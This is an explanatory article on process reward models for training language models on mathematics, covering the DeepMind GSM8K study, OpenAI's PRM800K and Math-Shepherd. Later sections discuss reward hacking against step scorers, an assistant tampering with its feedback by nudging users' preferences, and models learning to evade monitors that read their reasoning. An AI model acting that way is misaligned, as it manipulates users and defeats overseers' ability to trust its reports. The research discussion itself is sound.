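# Process reward models: scoring reasoning steps when training language models

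## What a step verifier is and how it enters training

A process reward model, or PRM, is a model that scores each step of a solution written by a language model. Researchers use the scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and shifts towards the kind of output that received higher numbers. The usual alternative is to check only the final answer. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. Mathematics has remained the main testing ground because a program can check a final answer instantly, while checking the working takes a competent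 reader.

### Policies, steps and reward models

The language model in training is the *policy*, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks the next action in each situation. In Uesato and colleagues' setup, the situation is the problem plus the steps so far, and the action is the next step. A *step* is whatever unit of the solution gets its own score, such as a line or paragraph in mathematics, or a single turn for an agent that calls tools. Step boundaries are a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to start each step on a new line so that software could find the boundaries. A *rollout* is a continuation that a model samples through to the end, starting from either the problem alone or a partial solution.

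An *outcome check* is a program that compares the final answer with a known answer or runs tests on code. Recent papers call this a verifiable reward. An *outcome reward model*, or ORM, is a trained model that replaces this check. It gives one score to a whole solution and also works on problems without a supplied answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an early version, a language model with a small extra output that labels a solution correct or incorrect.

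To train an ORM, researchers sample many solutions, run the outcome check on each, and record a label y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If r is the model's score, between 0 and 1, training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

L(ORM) = −[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

This number is close to zero when score and label agree, and it grows without limit as the model becomes confident of the wrong verdict. A PRM has the same loss with a *step label* yᵢ and a score rᵢ for each of the K steps, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, set it out:

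L(PRM) = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ) ], with i running from 1 to K

If a PRM scores the steps of a three-step solution 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and only the third step is wrong, the steps add 0.11, 0.22 and 0.36 to the loss, using natural logarithms. The total is 0.69, and each part of it adjusts the score of one step. An ORM that scored the whole solution 0.3 would have a loss of 0.36, which would not indicate which step was wrong.

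ORMs and PRMs differ more in their training labels than in their architecture. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues also makes a prediction after every step, but all the steps of one solution carry the same label, so its score midway through a solution estimates whether the final answer will be correct. Some PRMs output a score directly, while a *generative step verifier* writes out an analysis of a step before judging it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way to get a score from a generative verifier, which is to divide the probability it assigns to the word "yes" by its combined probability for "yes" and "no".

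### Three things a step score can mean

The loss works with any label between 0 and 1, whatever the label stands for. Papers use "PRM" for models that estimate any one of three different quantities, which makes the literature confusing.

A step label can record whether the step is correct. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, then counted every step before it as correct and every later step as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step up to the first error as positive, negative or neutral, and released the roughly 800,000 labels as the PRM800K dataset.

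A step's quality can also be defined as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues use this definition and estimate the potential by running rollouts from the step. A label based on the share of rollouts that reach the correct answer is called a *Monte Carlo label*. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the label is 0.25. A cruder version assigns a label of 1 if at least one rollout succeeds.

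The remaining quantity is progress, the change that a step makes in the chance of success. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why it can matter with a search procedure that must choose between a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position and a step that raises it by 0.20 from a poorer one. If it ranks by chance of success alone, it keeps the harmful step, because that step started from a good position.

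The three quantities can differ even in ordinary cases. The numbers below are invented, and each step starts from a position where the chance of success is 0.60.

| The step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| restates the problem accurately | yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| finds the substitution that cracks the problem | yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| derives a true identity that leads nowhere | yes | 0.20 | −0.40 |
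| makes a slip that the solver usually notices later | no | 0.50 | −0.10 |

A scorer of correctness would pass the useless identity and fail the slip, while the other two kinds would rank the slip higher. Correctness is a property of the step, but the chance of success also depends on which model continues from it. A stronger model can recover from more bad steps, and a weaker one is more likely to fail even after a good step.

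Researchers disagree about which of the three deserves the name. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve it for a model that scores correctness and call a predictor of success a value model, the standard term in reinforcement learning. They argue that mixing the two leads to poor scorers. Setlur and colleagues reject the idea that step rewards should mainly measure correctness, arguing that a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on its way to an answer. The disagreement comes partly from different goals, since a scorer has to judge correctness to locate errors but may not need to if it only has to help a policy reach more right answers.

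### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's user has to combine the step scores into one number, usually by multiplying them, taking the lowest or taking the last. For the solution scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.216, and the lowest and last scores are both 0.3. Now suppose the policy adds a harmless fourth step, such as restating the result, and the PRM scores it 0.9.

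| Rule | Three steps | With the harmless fourth step |
|---|---|---|
| product | 0.216 | 0.194 |
| minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| last score | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The product falls by a tenth, although the solution is no worse, and the minimum does not change. The last score triples and no longer reflects the doubt about the third step.

Lightman and colleagues chose to multiply the step scores rather than take the minimum, because the product gives the chance that every step is correct if the steps are treated as independent. They note that this slightly favors shorter solutions. The choice made little difference in their tests. The product led to correct answers on 78.2% of 500 problems and the minimum on 77.6%, a gap of three problems, and the order reversed when they counted neutral steps as negative.

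The choice does matter with Monte Carlo labels. If the scores are chances of success, a harmless fourth step should leave the chance unchanged, so a good scorer would give it about 0.3 rather than 0.9. The product would then drop from 0.216 to 0.065 because it would count the same doubt twice. The last score would stay at 0.3, which is correct because it already accounts for the earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues made this argument and tested it. For PRMs they trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last score picked clearly better solutions than the product or the minimum, but the trend was the opposite for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a judging language model. Progress scores should instead be added, since the changes along a solution sum to the final chance of success minus the initial one.

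### Selecting solutions and training the policy

The simpler use is *best-of-N*, which samples N solutions to a problem, scores them all and keeps the highest-ranked one, without changing the policy. N has ranged from 8 in tests by Zhang and colleagues to 1,860 in tests by Lightman and colleagues. A PRM can also guide the search before a solution is complete, using a beam search that extends only the best-scoring partial solutions at each step.

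In reinforcement learning, the *return* of a step is the total reward that training credits to it, usually its own reward plus all later ones. A return of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so training uses the *advantage*, which is how much better a step is than the average step from the same point, measured in expected reward. The update changes the policy to make steps with a positive advantage more probable and steps with a negative advantage less probable.

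When a model is rewarded only at the end, the problem of determining how much each step contributed to the reward is called *credit assignment*. If a forty-line argument fails because of line 12, the failure still counts against all forty lines.

Computing an advantage requires an estimate of the average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to make this estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network with a comparison within a group. The policy writes a group of solutions to the same problem, each solution gets a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25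 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token (word or word fragment) of the right solution then gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token of the others gets −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the policy learns nothing from the outcome check.

In the step-reward version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues normalize the step scores across the whole group in the same way. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards.

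Step scores need not replace the outcome check. A common design adds them to it with a weight:

R = o + α (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K)

Here o is 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, the r's are the step scores, and α sets how much they count. The return of step i is o plus α times the sum of the scores from rᵢ onward. Setlur and colleagues use a reward of this form, with progress in place of r. The choice of α can change which solution earns more. With α at 0.1, the example solution with its wrong answer earns 0.2, and a correct one-step solution that scores 0.9 earns 1.09. With α at 1, the wrong solution earns 2.0 and the correct one 1.9, because the wrong one has more step scores to add up.

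### What researchers hope for, and what worries them

Step verifiers are attractive partly because they give denser feedback. Lightman and colleagues point out that most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling another one wrong adds little information. Step labels show where the solution first went wrong. The policy can therefore still learn something from a group of four failed attempts if one of them stayed correct for more steps than the others.

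Step scores can also catch right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which an outcome check rewards in full. Uesato and colleagues were interested in these cases partly for safety reasons. Wrong answers are easy to filter out, but bad reasoning behind a right answer is much harder to notice. They also thought that steps people can follow might help expose systems that get good-looking results by deceptive means. Lightman and colleagues add that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while outcome supervision rewards a proxy for it. But these benefits depend on the scores measuring whether each step is correct. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels may give a false step a high score if the model usually still reaches the right answer.

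Training against a PRM risks *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. A PRM is a learned model and makes errors. In best-of-N those errors do limited damage, because the PRM only ranks what an unchanged policy wrote. Reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores well, including text that scores well by mistake, and the policy may end up writing text unlike anything in the PRM's training data. *VeriGate* (2026) warns for this reason against relying naively on PRMs as the main reward. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that automatic checks had removed a reward that models could game, and that PRMs bring it back at the level of steps. An outcome check is also a proxy, since it accepts answers that are right by luck, but persuasive writing does not affect whether it marks a final answer correct.

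Setlur and colleagues wrote in 2024 that PRMs with automatic labels had so far improved on ORMs by only 1–2%, particularly as rewards in reinforcement learning, and that this raised serious doubts about their usefulness. But *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls PRMs a key component for language models, in both training and selection.

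## Human-labelled steps: DeepMind's 2022 study and OpenAI's PRM800K

People labelled the training data for early PRMs by reading model-written solutions line by line and marking where the reasoning went wrong. Two studies of such labels had seemingly conflicting results. At DeepMind in 2022, step labels improved final answers little more than outcome labels did, although models trained on worked solutions reasoned more reliably. At OpenAI in 2023, a PRM trained on far more step labels than DeepMind had used picked clearly better answers than an ORM. Only the DeepMind researchers used step scores to train a policy.

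### Marking the first major mistake

Uesato and colleagues worked with a 70-billion-parameter language model and the GSM8K word problems. Their annotators saw a problem, the dataset's reference solution and a solution written by the model, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. A step could therefore be marked as a mistake even if it contained nothing false, so even these labels do not measure correctness alone.

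To find annotators who could follow the mathematics, the researchers tested 91 candidates, and 21 passed by finding the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers later dropped four who agreed with other annotators less than 75% of the time. This left 1,560 labeled solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels in total. To make the most of a small budget, the researchers had chosen only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

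The remaining annotators agreed on the first mistake in 92% of cases. At first the researchers also asked them to write a corrected version of the faulty step, but dropped this task because it was hard to explain precisely and hard to measure agreement on. Annotators tended to stay too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid approach.

### The training methods

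The researchers started from one of two policies. The first was the base model with five worked examples in its prompt (few-shot prompting). The second had undergone supervised fine-tuning to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They counted this imitation as process feedback because it gives the model a target for every step.

From either starting point they could add reinforcement learning by *expert iteration*. This method selects good solutions from the policy's own samples, fine-tunes the policy to imitate them, and repeats the cycle. They selected solutions in three ways:

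- In final-answer RL, the policy writes 96 solutions to each problem, and only those with the right answer can enter the training data.
- In ORM-RL, it also writes 96 solutions, and the one with the highest ORM score enters the training data.
- In PRM-RL, it writes 96 candidates for the next step. The candidate with the highest PRM score becomes part of the solution, and the process repeats until the solution has a final answer or reaches 15 steps.

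PRM-RL treats each step as a separate episode, so a step's reward doesn't include the scores of later steps. This makes it a milder use of a PRM than the summed returns described earlier.

At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the researchers used majority voting, choosing the most common answer. With a reward model, they added up the scores of all solutions that shared an answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer.

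They then measured two kinds of error. *Final-answer error* is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a method answers incorrectly. *Reasoning error*, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contain at least one incorrect step. To measure it, annotators read solutions to 200 correctly answered problems for each method.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

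| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| few-shot, then final-answer RL | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| few-shot, then final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| few-shot, then ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| imitation, then ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
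| imitation, then PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, training only on final answers gave a final-answer error within about a percentage point of that from imitating worked solutions. It used far less supervision, one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But its reasoning error was much higher, 19.8% against 11.4%, and using an ORM at test time did not eliminate the difference.

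In one problem from the study, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers gave the right answer, 12, but its reasoning included the statements that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day".

The study's best-known figures are a fall in final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and in reasoning error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The higher figures are the best earlier published results, which came from two other, larger models. The lower figures both come from the model that imitated human solutions and then went through ORM-RL. That model received both process and outcome feedback and never used the PRM. These figures therefore don't compare the two kinds of feedback.

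The table also shows that the choice between a PRM and an ORM made little difference. After imitation, selecting with the PRM instead of the ORM lowered final-answer error by 0.7 points and reasoning error by 0.9. In reinforcement learning, the ORM did slightly better on both measures, by about three test problems on final answers and less than one solution in 200 on reasoning. Reasoning error differed much more between models that had imitated worked solutions and models that had learned only from final answers.

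Uesato and colleagues suggest that the ORM had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the annotators' step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. This would also explain why ORM-RL cut the few-shot model's reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

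The comparison also did not isolate the effect of step labels. Because only 1,560 solutions had step labels, the researchers started the PRM from the trained ORM's parameters, so it began with everything the ORM had learned. The ORM had been trained on about 680,000 solutions, 96 for each of 7,118 training problems.

The reasoning errors are noisy as well. Two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether a right-answer solution was free of mistakes, but because most such solutions are correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. For the model with a 3.4% reasoning error, both annotators found a mistake in none of the solutions and at least one found a mistake in 6.8%, giving a range of 0% to 6.8%. The ranges for the best methods overlap almost completely.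 Final-answer training and imitation are further apart, with reasoning errors of 19.8% and 11.4%, but their ranges still overlap, at 7.9% to 31.7% and 4.8% to 18.0%.

Lower reasoning error may be useful when a system can decline to answer a question. When the researchers let the imitation model skip the 30% of problems with the lowest PRM scores, its final-answer error on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. This was a fivefold reduction, compared with a threefold one for the few-shot model trained on final answers. They think a reward model can estimate its own confidence better when correct steps usually accompany correct answers, but they did not test this explanation.

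### How OpenAI built PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human preferences, switched from GSM8K to a harder dataset called MATH, and collected about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's study.

Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A negative step was incorrect or unreasonable, a neutral step was correct and reasonable in context, and a positive step also made progress towards the solution. In practice the neutral label covered ambiguous cases, such as a poor suggestion that was technically valid or a subtly misleading statement, which let the researchers decide later how to treat them. When they scored solutions, they counted neutral steps as positive, so the scores mainly reflected correctness and carried little information about progress.

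Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one approach. For most of the project, labelers stopped at the first negative step. This kept the cost down, since finding the first mistake is enough to decide whether a solution is correct. It also simplified the comparison with outcome labels, because the step labels added only the location of the first error.

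In the project's first phase, labelers chose among several possible continuations at every step and could write their own if all were bad. Many solutions contained long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made no progress. This phase produced only about 5% of the dataset. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and the researchers chose which ones to show labelers.

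OpenAI's researchers chose *convincing wrong-answer solutions*, which the current PRM rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. Random samples contain many obvious errors, and labelling those does little to improve the PRM. A highly rated solution with a wrong answer, however, must contain at least one step that the PRM scored incorrectly. The second phase ran for ten rounds, and the researchers retrained the PRM on the new labels after each one.

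People provided 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and labels from tasks that people could not finish left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended correctly, but 73.1% of the steps were correct, because a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error.

The 12,000 problems include 4,500 from MATH's test set. The researchers moved these into training to avoid collecting too many solutions to the same problems, and tested on the remaining 500.

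### Best-of-N results on MATH

Choosing from 1,860 GPT-4 solutions per test problem, the PRM picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. It clearly beat both the ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting.

More samples give a scorer more correct solutions to choose from, but also more wrong ones that it might score too highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples increased, because the model sometimes wrote a wrong solution that the ORM scored above all the right ones. The PRM's accuracy did not fall on the same samples. Optimizing against the ORM exposed its errors here even though no policy was learning from the scores.

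The PRM also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five favorable outcomes out of 30 and gave the answer as 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob has two balls of the right color to choose from, not one.

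The researchers also tried 234 questions from recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in its original training, with 100 samples for each question.

| Exam | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

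The AP exams are American tests of college-level material for school students, and the AMC exams are mathematics competitions. The PRM did best on all of them, while the ORM beat majority voting only on the AMC. Each AP result is based on only 45 to 60 questions, so the individual gaps are uncertain, but the PRM's consistent lead makes it unlikely that its advantage came from test problems leaking into the training data.

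These results do not show that a PRM is a better reward for training. Lightman and colleagues kept the policy fixed and left reinforcement learning for later work. Their PRM was also trained on solutions from the same model whose solutions it then ranked, an advantage it would lose as the policy changed. They graded the chosen solutions only by final answer, so the study also does not show whether the PRM's picks had fewer reasoning errors.

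### A PRM as the labeler

The large experiment has a problem even as a comparison of scorers, because the PRM and ORM were trained on different data. The PRM's training set was full of convincing wrong answers, while the ORM's consisted of 100 random samples per problem and was about ten times larger. The researchers had tried to give each model the best data for its kind of supervision. An ORM trained only on PRM800K would have been trained mostly on wrong answers, and adding the PRM800K solutions to the random samples did not improve the ORM.

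A fair test would give both models the same solutions and change only the labels, but human labels cost too much to repeat the project in several versions. The researchers therefore used their large PRM in place of people. They trained small models, with roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, on between one and 200 solutions per problem. Each set of solutions received three kinds of labels:

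- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it considered wrong
- a single label per solution from the large PRM, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed
- a single label per solution from the final-answer check

A step failed if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative. The researchers set the threshold this low because the PRM tended to rate steps slightly too highly.

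When the small models picked among 500 solutions, the one trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. The second kind of label also beat the final-answer check by a noticeable margin, because it can mark a solution wrong when bad reasoning leads to the right answer. The PRM therefore outperforms an ordinary ORM for at least two reasons. Step labels avoid these false positives, and they show where the error is.

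The experiment removes the difference in training data, but its labels come from a larger PRM. The small PRM learns to reproduce those labels, including the mistakes, and they may be more consistent, and so easier to learn, than labels from many different people. The experiment is still the study's best evidence for step labels, because the solutions were identical and the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds.

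The researchers used the same substitute to test how they had chosen solutions for labeling. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and they built training sets in which 80% of the solutions were the most convincing wrong ones and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. They estimate this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution. Retraining the small PRM between rounds, as they had done for PRM800K, made the process unstable and brought no improvement. They still expect some form of retraining to help but say they have no concrete evidence.

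### Why the two studies differ

Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step supervision explains most of the apparent conflict. In their small-scale experiment, a PRM trained on few solutions performed about as well as an ORM trained on many, which matches the DeepMind result. The PRM performed better when both had plenty of data. They doubt that this benefit requires a very large model, since the small models benefited too.

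This explanation fits the numbers, but the studies also used different problems. GSM8K solutions are short, and an ORM may be able to learn which steps are sound from final answers alone. MATH problems are harder and their solutions are often longer, so locating an error is harder when the only label is whether the final answer is correct. The small OpenAI experiment varied the amount of data on MATH only, so it cannot separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the problems.

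Neither study trained a policy using rewards from a PRM that had plentiful human labels. Uesato and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of scorer and found almost no difference, but their PRM had little data. Lightman and colleagues had many more labels but did not train a policy.

### The safety argument and the reply

Both groups also had safety reasons for preferring step supervision. Lightman and colleagues preferred to reward reasoning that people endorse because a model rewarded for outcomes may learn to exploit the reward. Safer methods sometimes make a system less capable, an effect known as an *alignment tax*, and developers under competitive pressure may be unwilling to adopt them. Because their PRM selected better answers than the ORM, Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax. They hoped this would encourage developers to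 adopt it, but did not know whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

Uesato and colleagues make a more specific argument about tampering, where a system interferes with the feedback it receives. Suppose a company trains an assistant to maximize its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. The assistant could get more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, a later change in the users' preferences cannot raise the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence its users, but training would not encourage this.

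This argument depends on each step receiving only its own score, as in PRM-RL. If a step's return also includes all later scores, an early step that makes the evaluator more lenient gets a higher return from those scores, so the incentive to tamper comes back. It also comes back if the step label is an estimate of the final outcome.

People must also be able to judge the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging the design decisions takes expert knowledge. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

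The main reply is that a PRM scores what the model writes, and the written steps may not be how the model actually reaches its answer. Rewarding them could teach the model to write steps that score well while its internal computation does something else. The written reasoning would then look better but be less useful as evidence of what the model is doing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reasoning happens inside the neural network and that the written steps need not represent it, especially where a system might deceive.

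OpenAI has since addressed this risk in guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026. According to The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines advise that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to keep models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The advice does not rule out all step scoring. In the 2023 study the reasoning and the solution were the same text, but if a model reasons first and then writes up a solution, a PRM could score only the write-up.

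OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review examined the evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Showing reasoning to graders could plausibly make it less useful for monitoring, but some exposure does not necessarily do so.

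### The cost of human labels

*MM-PRM* (2025) describes human labels as high-quality but slow, costly and hard to scale, particularly in fields that require expert knowledge. DeepMind and OpenAI also had to check their labelers. OpenAI's labelers first had to complete 30 test items and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 control problems into each round and removed labelers whose quality dropped too far.

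Human labelling becomes more expensive as the reasoning gets longer and harder. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that people need more time to evaluate longer solutions, and that on problems near the limits of expert ability they may need a model's help to find errors. Reinforcement learning adds to the expense, because keeping the labels up to date with a changing policy would mean repeating much of the work.

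Zhang and colleagues found that a PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels located errors better than PRMs trained on larger, automatically labeled datasets. But they report that the prohibitive cost of human labels pushed researchers towards automatic methods, commonly Monte Carlo labeling.

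## Labels from sampled continuations: Math-Shepherd

Math-Shepherd, a method from Wang and colleagues, labels individual steps by checking final answers, which is very easy and doesn't require anyone to read the steps. It cuts a solution off after a step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many attempts reach the known answer.

### From continuations to labels

A model called the *completer* finishes each partial solution by sampling N rollouts. The resulting Monte Carlo label can be a *soft label*, the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer, or a *hard label*, which is 1 if any rollout does and 0 otherwise. Because each rollout continues from everything written so far, the label describes the whole partial solution, not just its newest step.

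Suppose the problem is to find the largest prime factor of 10,004, which is 61. A solution has the four steps below and ends with the answer 71. The completer is a small model that samples N = 8 continuations from each step, and the counts are invented.

| Step | Correct? | Rollouts that reach 61 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. writes 10,004 as 10⁴ + 4 | yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
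| 2. rewrites it as 102² − 20² | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. factors it into 122 × 82 | yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4. claims that 122 = 2 × 71 | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

Step 2 is correct and clever, but the completer fails to use it. It multiplies the squares out, gets back to 10,004, divides by 4 and wrongly treats 2,501 as prime (it is 41 × 61). All eight rollouts fail, so the step gets the lowest possible label. Step 4 is false, but two of its eight continuations calculate that 2 × 71 is 142 and correct the factor to 61, so the hard label marks the step as correct.

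The soft labels show that something went wrong at step 4, where the success rate falls from 0.875 to 0.25. But the false step still has a higher label than either of the first two steps, which are correct. Zhang and colleagues, who repeated the Math-Shepherd recipe, removed every step after the first one labeled 0. Doing that here would leave only steps 1 and 2, and a PRM would be trained to treat step 2 as the mistake.

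The number of rollouts affects the two kinds of label differently. If the completer succeeds from some point with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If the completer repairs a false step one time in ten, that step gets a hard label of 1 about 34% of the time with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. More rollouts therefore make the hard label more lenient. A soft label instead converges to p, the probability that a rollout from the step reaches the correct answer, but it is still imprecise with eight rollouts. When p is 0.5, the label's standard error is about 0.18 with eight rollouts, and halving it takes 32.

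Wang and colleagues labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared these labels with the automatic ones. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels were 86% accurate at N = 4 continuations per step. They became less accurate as N grew, which the researchers attributed to false positives, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. PRMs trained on either kind performed about equally well. The researchers used hard labels because these let them train the PRM as an ordinary language model that predicts one of two marker tokens.

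Math-Shepherd labeled its training data using a much smaller completer, Llemma-7B, with N = 8, so the 86% does not measure the accuracy of that data. It sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Removing duplicates left about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems.

### Picking among 256 solutions

The first test used best-of-N with 256 candidates per problem and scored each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly. MATH500 is the set of 500 test problems that OpenAI had used.

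| Policy | Test | Majority vote | ORM | Math-Shepherd PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | GSM8K | 88.0 | 91.8 | 93.2 |
| Llemma-34B | GSM8K | 82.6 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-67B | GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| LLaMA2-70B | MATH500 | 39.4 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| Llemma-34B | MATH500 | 44.2 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | MATH500 | 45.4 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM beat the ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 on MATH500. This helps explain the different results of the DeepMind and OpenAI studies, which used different problems and different amounts of step labeling. In Math-Shepherd, the same method produced plentiful labels for both datasets, and the PRM's advantage was still smaller on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ORM works well there because the solutions need fewer steps. The amount of labeling matters too, since the PRM led the ORM by about four points when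 both had only 10,000 training examples.

On MATH, Math-Shepherd's labels also produced a better PRM than PRM800K's human labels did. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labeling method, because Math-Shepherd's dataset was four times as large and its solutions came from open models like the ones being tested, while PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

The size of the PRM also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter PRM got worse at picking solutions as the number of candidates grew, and it did worse than majority voting when scoring solutions from a 70-billion-parameter policy.

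### A reward after every step

Wang and colleagues then trained a policy against a PRM with plentiful labels, which neither earlier study had done. They used two versions of PPO, one with a single reward from an ORM at the end of the solution and one with a reward from the PRM at the end of each step. They fine-tuned a third policy without reinforcement learning, on solutions selected from its own samples, eight per question. They built all the reward models on Mistral-7B, and the scores below come from a single answer per problem.

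| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| supervised fine-tuning only | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| then fine-tuning on selected samples | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| then PPO, ORM reward at the end | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| then PPO, PRM reward at each step | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

Step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 6.2 points on GSM8K and 4.4 on MATH. Using the ORM's rewards instead gave most of the same improvement, with scores 2.3 points lower on GSM8K (about 30 test problems) and 1.7 lower on MATH (about 85).

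This experiment compared step scores with the scores of a learned ORM. Because the training problems had known answers, the researchers could instead have rewarded the policy by checking its final answers directly, which avoids an ORM's mistakes about whether an answer is right. The results therefore support using step scores over a learned outcome score, but they don't show whether step scores would work better than the direct check or improve on it when the two are combined.

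The PRM no longer beat majority voting on MATH500 after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, choosing among 256 Mistral-7B solutions with the PRM gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for voting. Afterwards the figures were 41.1% and 42.3%, although the PRM stayed ahead on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues think the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved policy, and suggest repeating the cycle with a new one. Combining the PRM with voting still gave their best Mistral-7B results, 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH500.

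### Finding the first error by binary search

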